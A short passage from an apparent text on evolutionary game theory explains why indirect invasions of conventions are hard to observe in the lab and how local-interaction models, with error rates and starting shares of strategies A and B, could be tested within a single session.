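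Indirect invasions are similarly hard to observe because they depend on slow neutral drift, and laboratory groups are small and meet for only an hour or two.

Models of local interaction are much easier to test because they predict fast change. In the circle of 40 players described earlier, an error rate of 4 per cent would shorten the average wait for two adjacent mistakes to about 17 rounds, so B could spread to everyone within a single session. Experimenters could also start groups at chosen shares of A and B and see which way they move. This would test the basins directly, without waiting for a rare run of errors.
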